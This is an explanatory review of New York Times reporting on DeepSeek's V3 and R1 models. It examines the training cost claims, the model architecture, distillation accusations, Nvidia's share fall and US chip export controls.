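# New York Times coverage of DeepSeek and China's frontier AI models

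## DeepSeek's models and how the Times reported them

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, which Liang Wenfeng founded in July 2023. It builds large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and lets anyone download most of them. On 20 January 2025 it released a model called R1 that performed nearly as well as the best American systems. A week later DeepSeek's phone app was the most downloaded free app on Apple's US store, and the American chipmaker Nvidia lost roughly $600 billion of market value in one day.

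The New York Times had published its first long report on the company four days before that fall. Many explainers, news stories and columns soon followed. The reporters relied on share prices, interviews, DeepSeek's statements about itself, and comparisons of the models and of how people used them. These kinds of evidence differ a good deal in how much they can prove, which was easy to miss in the last week of January.

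### A hedge fund's laboratory

DeepSeek's money and first chips came from its parent, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang co-founded in 2015. High-Flyer is a "quantitative" fund, meaning its software picks trades by finding patterns in market data. The Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies) emphasizes this parentage in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. A trading firm whose profits can depend on billionths of a second gets very good at running data centres, a skill AI laboratories pay well for.

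The fund also had many AI chips, or GPUs, which train and run models by doing huge numbers of simple calculations, many at once. Nvidia makes most of the good ones. Liang told an interviewer in 2023 that High-Flyer had grown from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, according to Financial Times reporting that CSIS cites, it had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, then the world's most advanced AI chips, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. Only four other Chinese companies had that many, all of them big technology firms. The news agency AFP's *Five things to know about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek* (2026) calls DeepSeek a "side project" of the fund, which is right about its origin but understates the hardware behind it.

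The US government began to limit such purchases in October 2022 with export controls that barred the sale to China of chips above certain thresholds of processing power and interconnect speed, the rate at which chips pass data to one another. Nvidia responded with the H800, a weakened version of its H100 that complied with the rules. Chinese firms could legally buy it until the government tightened the thresholds in October 2023. DeepSeek says it used H800s to train V3, the base model for R1.

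### Two models, often confused

DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, is a general-purpose model that starts answering a question at once. DeepSeek made its reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, by training V3 further. Matt Sheehan, in the Carnegie Endowment's *Chips, China, and a Lot of Money* (2025), describes R1 as working through a long chain of logic before it answers, an approach that OpenAI had pioneered in 2024. The extra steps use more computing power for each answer and help mostly in mathematics, programming and logic.

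Readers of the Times's DeepSeek coverage need to distinguish V3 from R1, because the famous figures of about $6 million and about 2,000 chips are for V3, while the panic was about R1.

Both are open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, alter it and build products on it. The Times usually calls this "open source" and has explained it as sharing the underlying code. That is slightly imprecise, since DeepSeek released the weights but not the data it trained them on. Outsiders can use the weights to measure how good the model is, but they can't work out from them how much it cost to make.

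### From Christmas to the crash

DeepSeek released V3 the day after Christmas, with a research paper explaining how it had built the model. According to the Times, the company released its free chatbot app, which ran on V3, on 10 January. R1 came out on 20 January, the day of Donald Trump's second inauguration. The Times published its first long report on Thursday 23 January. Over the weekend the app rose to the top of Apple's app chart, and on Monday 27 January technology shares fell.

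Investors had a month to react to V3 and its low stated cost, and mostly did not. Times writers attributed the delayed reaction to R1. Cade Metz, a technology reporter, wrote that R1's release eventually set off the panic, late in the week and over the weekend. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, began *Why DeepSeek Could Change What Silicon Valley Believes About A.I.* with the 22-page R1 paper, which researchers needed a few days to digest. Both accounts are plausible, but a reporter can't demonstrate either, because the paper, the app's popularity and the press coverage all arrived in the same few days.

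### What the first article established

Metz and Meaghan Tobin wrote that first report, *How Chinese AI startup DeepSeek is competing with Silicon Valley giants* (2025). Other outlets reprinted it, and a blog reposted it two days later as *China's AI Startup DeepSeek Is Challenging US With Much Cheaper System*. The article is about V3 and gives one sentence to R1, which had come out three days earlier: "This month, it released an impressive reasoning model of its own." A photograph published with the article was taken on 15 January, so the reporting had begun before R1 was released, which probably explains why R1 gets so little space.

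Metz and Tobin's main claim was that DeepSeek's chatbot answered questions, solved logic problems and wrote programs as capably as anything on the market, judging by the benchmark tests (standard sets of scored questions) that American companies used. They also cited Reuven Cohen, a technology consultant in Toronto, who had used V3 since late December and found it comparable to the latest systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and much cheaper.

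The claim has held up, though one consultant is thin support for it and a benchmark tests only what its questions cover. CSIS later judged DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best that American firms had introduced in mid-2024. Metz and Tobin also kept to the important qualification "on the market," noting that OpenAI had already shown a stronger system, o3, that was not yet widely available to the public.

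The second claim was about the number of chips. The reporters wrote that leading companies trained their chatbots on 16,000 or more, while DeepSeek's engineers "said they needed only about 2,000". The reporters were right to attribute that figure to the engineers, because it came from DeepSeek's own paper, as did the cost of about $6 million, and the company did not respond to their requests for comment. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University told them that the shortage of chips in China had forced the engineers to train more efficiently. That would explain the figure if it is true, but doesn't verify it. According to CSIS, American university researchers have since reproduced some of the results in the V3 and R1 papers, which is good evidence for the methods but doesn't confirm the chip count.

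The third was the open release, which anyone could confirm by downloading the weights. Metz and Tobin devoted much of the article to it. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told them that the centre of gravity of open-source AI was moving to China. He said this could be a "huge danger" for the United States, because its developers might end up building on Chinese technology.

In his own laboratory, for example, Stoica and his students had used $450 of computing power to build Sky-T1, a system that rivalled OpenAI's o1 on certain tests. They built it on two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The reporters added that Sky-T1 was weaker than DeepSeek's system and that such techniques were unlikely to carry anyone past the leaders. The $450 also excludes whatever Alibaba spent on its two models. The distinction between a cheap last step and the expensive work before it also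 matters when assessing DeepSeek's own costs.

The article also reported that DeepSeek hired new graduates of top Chinese universities, offering them high salaries and the freedom to choose their research questions. Zihan Wang, an engineer who had worked on an earlier model, said the company also hired people with no computing background to help its models with poetry and with China's notoriously hard college entrance exam.

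### The burst of coverage

On the day of the fall, Jason Karaian and Joe Rennison wrote the market story, *China's A.I. Advances Spook Big Tech Investors on Wall Street*, and Metz published an explainer, *What to Know About DeepSeek and How It Is Upending A.I.* Ana Swanson and Tobin wrote about the chip rules. An Indian newspaper ran their piece as *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?*, and it is probably the one that The Wire China listed under a Times headline beginning "Do DeepSeek's A.I. Advances Mean U.S. Tech Controls". Other outlets often retitle syndicated Times articles, so the headline on a reprint is poor evidence of how the Times framed the story.

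Li Yuan (2025) described the celebration on Chinese social media, where people saw the news as a lift for a discouraged industry in a stagnant economy. For *First impressions of DeepSeek's AI chatbot* (2025), another writer tried the product and asked it what made it better than its American rivals. It listed low cost, customisation and a command of Chinese language and culture. The answer shows how the chatbot writes, but it is weak evidence that the chatbot has these strengths. The Times published an article on Meta, DeepSeek and open source on 29 January, and *DeepSeek's answers include Chinese propaganda, researchers say* (2025) on 31 January.

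The Times covered DeepSeek less often after that. In March 2025 Tobin and Claire Fu reported that Chinese officials were starting to use DeepSeek in courtrooms and on crisis lines. In February 2026 Metz reported that Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, had accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms of harvesting Claude's output to train their own systems.

| Date | Author | Subject | Genre | Main evidence |
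|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Jan 2025 | Metz and Tobin | V3 and its rivals | News | DeepSeek's paper, benchmarks, interviews |
| 27 Jan 2025 | Karaian and Rennison | Market fall | News | Share prices, company claims |
| 27 Jan 2025 | Metz | What DeepSeek is | Explainer | DeepSeek's paper, benchmarks, engineers' views |
| Late Jan 2025 | Swanson and Tobin | Export controls | Explainer | Interviews, earlier Times reporting on smuggling |
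| Late Jan 2025 | Yuan | Reaction in China | Reaction piece | State media and social media |
| 28 Jan 2025 | Roose | Silicon Valley's assumptions | Column | The R1 paper, the writer's judgement |
| 28 Jan 2025 | The New York Times | Trying the chatbot | First-person test | The writer's own use |
| 31 Jan 2025 | The New York Times | Propaganda in answers | News | Outside researchers, the Times's own prompts |
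| 18 Mar 2025 | Tobin and Fu | Use by Chinese officials | News | Reported cases of use |
| 23 Feb 2026 | Metz | Anthropic's accusation | News | A rival company's claims |

Most readers that Monday would have turned to Metz's explainer, which is a good one. He answered questions a newcomer would ask, such as why the market was reacting now and whether the technology was as good as OpenAI's, in a paragraph or two each. He explained DeepSeek's saving on chips mainly by a method called "mixture of experts", which he described as spreading the analysis of data across several specialised models while losing little time moving data between places. Strictly, the experts are parts of one large network, and the saving comes from passing each piece of text through only a few of them. He also gave the other side of the chip argument, which is that more chips still let a company run more experiments,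 and reported that some experts thought the export controls were too recent to have shown their full effect.

However, the explainer does not independently confirm the first article's facts. It repeats almost word for word the comparison of 16,000 chips with 2,000 and the passage about controls forcing Chinese researchers to get creative. The numbers in both articles came from one source, DeepSeek. Some of the wording also became more definite. The first article said V3 "could match" the leading chatbots, while the explainer said it "matched" them.

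The Times also made a small error about who bought the chips. Metz wrote that DeepSeek had acquired thousands of Nvidia chips by 2021, and Swanson and Tobin wrote that it had at least 10,000 A100s by the same year. DeepSeek did not exist until 2023. The buyer was High-Flyer, as Metz and Tobin had correctly written on 23 January.

### Did DeepSeek make consumer products?

In the first article, Metz and Tobin also wrote, incorrectly, that "DeepSeek does not make any products for consumers ..." In the explainer four days later, Metz correctly reported that the company had released its first free chatbot app on 10 January, almost two weeks before the first article appeared.

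Other sources put the launch slightly later. The Chinese technology site Pandaily gave 13 January in *AI Assistant DeepSeek Official App Launched* (2025), and DeepSeek (2025) announced on 15 January that the app was "now officially available" on Apple's and Google's stores. The dates may differ because the app was released in stages. Even by the latest date, the app was eight days old when the article ran. DeepSeek had also let people try a preview of R1 through a chat page in November 2024, and Metz and Tobin's article refers to "the DeepSeek chatbot".

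The most likely explanation is that the sentence had become outdated. In 2024 DeepSeek described itself as a research company with no immediate plans to commercialise, and the app was free and carried no advertising. But the text mentions both R1 and Trump's inauguration, so someone did update it after the launch.

The mistake hardly affects the article's argument about chips and benchmarks, but it matters more for what the article says about censorship. Metz and Tobin inferred that DeepSeek's technology escaped the strictest part of China's AI regulations, which makes consumer-facing systems comply with the government's controls on information. That inference no longer had a basis once DeepSeek had an app. The 31 January article on propaganda then gave readers reason to doubt the conclusion too. Researchers at NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had found that the chatbot misstated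 remarks by Jimmy Carter in a way that favoured Beijing's position on Taiwan, and Times reporters got similar results with their own prompts. Such answers could come from the training data as easily as from a regulator's demands, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was free of China's information controls.

It is unclear whether the Times ever corrected the sentence. It appears in both the copy that The Star published in Malaysia and the blog's repost, so a syndication editor did not add it. Neither copy carries a correction, but a copy made soon after publication would not show a later one. The paper's reporters got the facts right in their next articles. Metz gave the app's launch date, and Tobin and Swanson reported that the chatbot had shot to the top of Apple's chart.

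## What the companies claimed about cost and copying

The figure of about $6 million comes from a table in DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), released with V3. DeepSeek estimated the cost of renting the chips by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by $2, its assumed hourly rental price for an H800.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
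|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (learning from a huge body of text) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (learning to handle long documents) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (learning to answer as users want) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's cluster had 2,048 H800s, so each chip ran for about 1,361 hours, or just under 57 days. DeepSeek could measure the hours but assumed the hourly price of each chip. At $3 an hour, the same run would have cost $8.4 million.

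Right after giving the total, the engineers wrote that it left out "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to find out what that component contributes. The total also leaves out salaries, data and the purchase of the chips, because it covers only chip time.

During post-training, DeepSeek improved V3's reasoning by training it on the output of an R1-series model it already had in-house. The 5,000 hours also can't include building that model if it took anything close to the 147,000 hours DeepSeek later reported for R1.

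### The Times's wording and the comparison with Meta

In The New York Times's first report, Metz and Tobin specified that the $6 million was the cost of "raw computing power" for V3. That was accurate, but a newcomer would be unlikely to realize how much the word "raw" excluded, especially after reading the quotation that followed. Chris Nicholson, a venture capital investor, said that far more companies have $6 million to spend than have $100 million or $1 billion. That is true, but a company with only $6 million could not have made V3.

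Metz returned to the subject in a February 2025 explainer, which The Star in Malaysia ran as *How did DeepSeek build its AI with less money?* He used the phrase "raw computing power" again near the top. Near the end, he added that the sum covered only training the final version and that the engineers had spent more on earlier research. DeepSeek's paper had included that caveat since December.

Both articles put V3's cost at about a tenth of what Meta had spent on its latest AI technology. Meta's largest model at the time was Llama 3.1 405B. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces the training time Meta published for the 405B model, and Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the model's size and the amount of training text.

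| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 37 billion | 405 billion |
| Training text, in tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| Calculations, roughly | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| GPU-hours | 2.79 million (H800) | 30.84 million (H100) |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $5.6 million | $61.7 million |

Meta used 11 times as many GPU-hours, so "a tenth" is fair if it refers to chip time for both companies' final training runs. The gap in cost may be a little wider, because Meta's H100s are better than DeepSeek's chips and probably rent for more.

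The same numbers allow a rough check on DeepSeek's claim. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per parameter for each token. This gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations for Llama, the total Meta published, and about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for V3. Dividing these totals by the GPU-hours gives about 330 trillion calculations a second per chip for DeepSeek and about 340 trillion for Meta. DeepSeek therefore did not need an improbably fast cluster to finish in the time it reported. Anyone can confirm V3's size from the released weights, but DeepSeek is the only source for the amount of training text.

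### How DeepSeek saved computing power

Most of the gap with Meta comes from the number of parameters used for each token. Meta chose a "dense" design, which uses every parameter for every token, because its engineers thought a mixture of experts would be less stable to train. V3 has 671 billion parameters, more than Llama, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token.

In his February explainer, Metz described a mixture of experts as many separate networks, "one for poetry, one for computer programming", one for biology and so on, perhaps 100 in total. In his description, a "generalist" network coordinated them, like an editor overseeing specialist reporters. This helps explain why the method saves work, but V3's design is different.

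V3 passes each token through 61 layers, and 58 of them each have their own 256 experts, plus a shared expert that handles every token. In each of those 58 layers, a small calculation scores the token against the 256 experts and picks the best eight. The layer runs the token through those eight and the shared expert, so a token passes through hundreds of experts in all. The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to the experts with higher scores.

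These experts can develop specialities during training, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* has an appendix on such patterns in two smaller models. But nobody assigned them subjects, and the model has no separate network for a subject such as poetry that could run by itself. The shared expert resembles Metz's generalist in that it processes every token, but it does not coordinate the other experts, because the layer only adds its output to theirs.

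Metz also wrote that DeepSeek's trick was pairing the experts with the generalist. The engineers had used that arrangement in earlier models. The technique they presented as new in V3 was a way to keep all the experts busy. If a few experts get most of the tokens, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adjusting each expert's score slightly, down when the expert has too much work and up when it has too little. The adjustment affects only which experts the layer picks, not how much weight their outputs get.

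Spreading the experts over many chips means the chips have to exchange a lot of data. DeepSeek's engineers found that moving this data would take about as long as the calculations, a serious problem on H800s. They limited each token to experts on at most four machines and arranged the work so that chips could send data while calculating. Metz covered this more briefly, writing that the engineers were very good at the complicated code that tells GPUs what to do.

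The other main saving was in arithmetic. DeepSeek stored numbers in 8 bits of memory where most developers use 16, which Metz compared to shortening pi to 3.14. In theory, using 8 bits doubles the speed. However, 8 bits can cover only a narrow range of values, and one unusually large number can ruin the accuracy of the rest. The engineers therefore rescaled the numbers in small groups, so that an outlier would affect only its own group. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision, so Metz oversimplified when he wrote that DeepSeek squeezed "each number" into 8 bits.

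Metz explained that DeepSeek stretched the answer to each multiplication across 32 bits, though more exactly, the extra precision is for adding the answers up. A neural network sums thousands of products at a time, and an H800 working with 8-bit numbers keeps only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek's code therefore moves the running total into 32-bit storage after every 128 products. When the engineers tried the whole method on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25% of what they got with 16-bit numbers.

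The savings from the 8-bit arithmetic are hard to estimate. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers and still got about as many calculations per second from each chip as DeepSeek did. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's faster arithmetic mostly made up for time lost to communication.

### How V3's cost became R1's

In late January 2025, the only training cost figure available was for V3, not R1. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, wrote that R1's training cost was unknown and that the $5.5 million was for V3. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) also distinguished V3's training cost from the low price DeepSeek charged for using R1. Sam Winter-Levy was less precise in a Carnegie Endowment discussion of the market turmoil. He said the company claimed to have trained "its model" for less than $6 million, and most listeners would have taken that to mean R1.

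Metz and Tobin did not make this mistake. Metz's February explainer is less clear, at least in The Star's copy, which names neither V3 nor R1. It opens with the fall in the markets, then gives the cost from a paper "published just after Christmas", which was the V3 paper. A reader who knew that R1 had set off the panic could easily assume the cost was R1's, though Metz did not say so.

DeepSeek gave a cost figure for R1 itself in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reported 147,000 H800 GPU hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed price of $2 an hour.

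About 101,000 of those hours went to R1-Zero, an experimental model that learned by trial and error. For each question it produced 16 answers. Where the question had a definite answer, as in mathematics, software could check the answers, and training favoured those that scored above the average of the 16. On a mathematics competition for American high school students, R1-Zero's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the engineers used cleaned-up examples of it to start training R1. R1 took another 41,000 hours, and preparing training examples took 5,000. The total leaves out the engineers' earlier experiments with a smaller model on A100s.

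Adding V3's $5.576 million gives a total of $5.87 million. Anyone who said in January that training R1 had cost about $6 million was therefore right by luck, if they meant only the final runs.

The new figure then caused the opposite confusion. *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, Scientific American's reprint of Nature's news story, gave the cost of making R1 as $300,000 in the line under its headline. The article itself correctly explained that this was in addition to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

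### Is $6 million a fair figure?

Two days after the market fall, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *DeepSeek* that people were using V3's cost figure in a "highly bogus way". He agreed that DeepSeek had worked very cheaply, but objected to treating the rental value of V3's computing time as the full cost of creating R1. The extra computing for R1 turned out to be small, but his other points stand. DeepSeek trained V3 on its own cluster rather than on rented chips, and it also had to pay engineers and assemble data.

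Metz put the price of the best GPUs at $40,000 each, so 2,048 of them would cost about $82 million. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that High-Flyer and DeepSeek had invested a total of more than $500 million in GPUs. These sums give a better idea than $6 million of what it costs to own a laboratory like DeepSeek's, though neither is the cost of V3, because the chips remain useful for other work.

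Lennart Heim and Sihao Huang, writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, also listed staff time, preliminary experiments, data and infrastructure among the missing costs. They wrote that DeepSeek's efficiency may have depended on earlier access to plenty of chips, since engineers find cheaper methods by trying many that fail. If so, the excluded research is a large part of why the final run was cheap. But they did not find the reported cost suspicious, because training a model of a given ability has become cheaper over time for everyone, and they saw V3 as part of that trend.

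Metz replied to the critics that "the same is true of any cutting-edge AI project". He was right about the comparison with Meta, whose 30.84 million GPU-hours also leave out research and salaries. But his reply doesn't apply when the American figure is a company's whole development budget. Gregory Allen of CSIS made this point to a House committee in *Written Testimony*, calling it unfair to compare DeepSeek's $5 million with the hundreds of millions that American firms are said to need. He was slightly inaccurate in describing the $5 million as the cost of pre-training alone, since it includes a little post-training.

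Metz acknowledged that the research was expensive, but he said the experiments behind such a breakthrough cost "millions of dollars – if not billions – in electrical power". That can't be right if he meant electricity alone. At 700 watts a chip, the rating Meta gives for its H100s, V3's final run used about two million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $200,000 at ten cents each.

### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

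DeepSeek's rivals offered distillation as another explanation for its low costs. A developer distills a strong model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. In late January OpenAI told the Times that it was "reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have inappropriately distilled our models". PetaPixel's *OpenAI Claims DeepSeek Took All of its Data Without Consent* (2025) reprinted the statement under a headline that greatly overstated OpenAI's claim.

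The public evidence of distillation was thin. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had found signs of distillation but, according to AIN (2025), declined to give details. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing If DeepSeek-Linked Group Took OpenAI Data* relied on unnamed people, who said that Microsoft had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on OpenAI's API, the paid service that lets other companies' software use its models. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had spoken of "substantial evidence" on Fox News. Nolan (2025), in Fortune, pointed out that OpenAI would struggle to prove its case without seeing DeepSeek's internal data.

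Anyone using V3 could see that it often claimed to be a model made by OpenAI, and Ball thought this made it very likely that DeepSeek had trained on OpenAI's output. But the web is full of text copied from ChatGPT, so V3 could have picked up the claim without DeepSeek intending it. Guo and colleagues later wrote that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have gained knowledge from other powerful models indirectly. They denied adding OpenAI's output on purpose in the last phase of pre-training.

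DeepSeek's researchers also told Nature's referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure, but that other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it was good enough without copying. Those attempts are the best evidence on the question because they don't depend on trusting DeepSeek. They mean copying isn't needed to explain R1's reasoning, but they can't rule it out. DeepSeek's denials are narrower than the accusation, which was about OpenAI's output in general. R1's training also included about 200,000 examples of tasks such as writing, translation and answering factual questions, some of them reused from V3.

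Anthropic's accusation a year later, which Metz covered for the Times, was much more specific. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these, about 1%, to DeepSeek. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others asked it to grade answers or rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form acceptable to censors. Anthropic said it had used data attached to the requests to trace the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing suggested to the company that the accounts were splitting the traffic.

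Outsiders can't check that attribution, since Anthropic described the evidence without publishing it. The scale is also hard to interpret. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples in one stage of R1's training, and Mowshowitz mentioned a test in which 17,000 were enough to produce a strong reasoning model, so 150,000 good exchanges could be valuable. But Anthropic gave no dates for DeepSeek's activity and did not connect it to V3 or R1, so the accusation only weakly supports what OpenAI had alleged in 2025. Anthropic also used the accusation to argue for export controls, claiming that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on American models. The number of exchanges does not show that this was true of DeepSeek. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the story.

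Many people had little sympathy for the accusers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, recalled that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its output to build competing models, but they also give customers ownership of that output. The law firm Winston & Strawn concluded that OpenAI probably had no copyright to enforce against DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek might use the same defence of its training methods that OpenAI had used against the Times.

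In their first report on DeepSeek, Metz and Tobin disclosed that The New York Times was suing OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement over the use of its news content in AI systems, and that both companies denied the claims. The disclosure became more relevant a few days later, when OpenAI complained to the paper that someone else had trained on its work without permission. The lawsuit gives the Times an interest in how readers judge OpenAI, though it is hard to see how that could have distorted an on-the-record statement from OpenAI's spokeswoman.

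## What share prices and interviews showed about Nvidia and export controls

Investors acted on DeepSeek's cost claim long before outsiders had tested much of it. Karaian and Rennison reported in the Times that Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% on Monday 27 January 2025, which took roughly $600 billion off the company's market value. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 3.1%. Three companies in the power business, Constellation Energy, GE Vernova and Vistra, each lost more than 20%, because investors had expected data centres to use a great deal of electricity.

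The reporters explained that DeepSeek seemed to need only a fraction of the usual number of chips, so investors began to doubt both Nvidia's high valuation and the huge sums that companies such as Alphabet and Meta were spending on AI. The reporters blurred the distinction between DeepSeek's two models a little. They wrote that the company unveiled its new system in December and then drew attention in late January with a paper on how it built "the technology", but the system was V3 and the paper was about R1.

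### What a one-day fall can prove

The $600 billion was a fall in Nvidia's market value, not a loss of cash. Market value is the share price multiplied by the number of shares, so it moves whenever investors change their minds about future profits. A 17% fall doesn't mean that most investors expected Nvidia's business to collapse. If they thought there was a one-in-three chance that cheap models would halve the company's value, and that otherwise nothing would change, the shares should have fallen by about 17%.

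The mix of winners and losers is better evidence of what investors were thinking. According to *How Chinese AI company DeepSeek shook up US markets, by the numbers* (2025), 351 S&P 500 stocks rose that day, even though the index fell. Apple, which had come late to AI, gained more than 3%, and Meta gained slightly. The heaviest losses were among companies that sell chips, data-centre capacity or electricity. General bad news about the economy would not have produced this pattern, so Karaian and Rennison were probably right about the cause.

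But traders were relying on the same paper as everyone else, so the fall is no evidence that DeepSeek's claim was true. It also didn't show whether cheaper AI would mean fewer chips. Analysts at the investment firm Bernstein told clients that fast-growing demand would absorb any computing power that efficiency freed up: "We are still going to need, and get, a lot of chips."

Economists call this the Jevons paradox. If the computing needed for a task falls by 90% and people then run 20 times as many tasks, total computing doubles. The argument depends on how strongly people respond to the lower cost, which nobody could know in January 2025.

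### What happened to demand

Nvidia's later sales are a much better test. The table's 2024 figures are calculated from the growth rates Nvidia reported a year later, and the 2026 figures come from Nvidia's November 2026 results.

| Quarter ending in | Total revenue | Data-centre revenue |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | about $35 billion | about $31 billion |
| October 2025 | $57.0 billion | $51.2 billion |
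| October 2026 | $115.8 billion | $107.6 billion |

Data-centre revenue more than tripled in two years, so Bernstein was right, and anyone who sold Nvidia shares because they expected chip demand to shrink by 2026 was wrong. Signs of this growth appeared early. CSIS reported that the price of renting H100s from Amazon jumped after DeepSeek's release, as customers rushed to run its models. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon also announced plans to spend nearly 50% more on chips and data centres in 2025.

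It is harder to say whether efficiency caused the growth. Companies may have bought more chips because DeepSeek made AI cheaper or for other reasons, and the sales figures are consistent with both explanations.

Nvidia's share price is a poor guide to its sales. The shares reached a record $239.24 in October 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the company then lost more than $2 trillion in value by early December. This was over three times the DeepSeek loss, even though Nvidia was reporting that its revenue had doubled in a year. During those weeks there was also a scandal over its chief executive, and the US tightened its rules on China.

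### The same scare in July 2026

Investors had another DeepSeek-like shock when Moonshot AI, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of distillation, released an open-weight model called Kimi K3. Moonshot said the model could rival the best American systems. On 17 July an index of semiconductor shares fell 3.9% in early trading, which put it in a bear market, at least 20% below its peak. The Edge Singapore reported that K3 had triggered the sell-off.

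K3 can't explain most of that bear market, because the index must already have been down about 17% that morning for a 3.9% drop to take it past the 20% mark. The slump also continued for reasons that had little to do with Moonshot. Axios' *Investors cool on red-hot chip stocks* (2026) reported that by late July, shares in the South Korean memory-chip maker SK Hynix had dropped 19% after the company announced a six-fold rise in quarterly profit. Most chip stocks were still up for the year.

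Some analysts soon withdrew the comparison with DeepSeek. Quartz's *A little-known Chinese AI startup shook Wall Street* explained that a model as large as K3 still needs a lot of computing power to run. Nvidia's revenue in its next quarter, which began in late July, was 20% higher than in the quarter before.

### Did the export controls fail?

An argument about US policy also began the week of the DeepSeek crash. Swanson and Tobin asked in the Times whether the chip controls had failed, and gave a mixed answer. Washington had been slow to close a gap in its rules, which let Chinese companies stockpile H800s legally until late 2023. DeepSeek already had a supply of A100s from before the controls. The shortage of chips then pushed Chinese engineers to get more out of the ones they had. But the reporters also wrote that the controls had "clearly held back China's AI development".

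The H800 gap arose because the October 2022 rules let a chip exceed the limit on processing power if its interconnect was slow enough. According to CSIS, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design such a chip. They did not know that Nvidia builds fuses into its chips to switch off defective parts. Nvidia made a legal version of the A100, the A800, by blowing fuses on finished chips to slow their interconnect, and the H800 needed only minor redesign.

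Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022, but the new rules didn't come until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China over roughly that year exceeded $9 billion, although that total includes chips that few people use for AI. Jimmy Goodrich of RAND told Swanson and Tobin that a faster ban would certainly have made V3 harder to produce.

Swanson and Tobin slightly overstated the case when they wrote that the weakened chips gave Chinese companies "practically the same results". Liang has said that Chinese companies need two to four times as much computing power to match others' results, and CSIS takes this as a reference to the H800's limitations. He has an interest in stressing DeepSeek's difficulties, but his engineers did work hard to get around slow connections between chips.

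Liang also provides the best evidence for the claim that export controls held China back. In July 2024 he said that bans on advanced chips were DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. When DeepSeek limited new registrations during the rush to sign up in January, it blamed cyberattacks. CSIS thought a chip shortage was far more likely, but it inferred this from the number of new users.

### Did DeepSeek have banned chips?

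Swanson and Tobin wrote that there was no evidence DeepSeek had used smuggled chips. They then quoted Alexandr Wang, chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. Wang said DeepSeek probably had about 50,000 H100s, "which they obviously can't talk about". This is a guess, and it is hard to disprove because DeepSeek's silence would also be consistent with having no H100s.

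SemiAnalysis also arrived at 50,000, but for a different group of chips. Its figure covers Nvidia's "Hopper" generation: at least 10,000 H100s, another 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China after the H800 ban. Wang may have heard the total for all Hopper chips and applied it to the H100, the best-known of them. If SemiAnalysis is right, most of DeepSeek's Hopper chips were types that Nvidia could legally sell in China, though it has never been allowed to sell the H100 there. However, SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous sources.

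None of this conflicts with DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, because the company could have owned other chips that it didn't use for V3. Researchers at the University of Virginia, in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025), could not confirm the statement but calculated that DeepSeek's methods would give the reported efficiency on that hardware. They found no technical evidence that the company had evaded the export controls. To be more certain, they would have had to buy the same chips and repeat the work.

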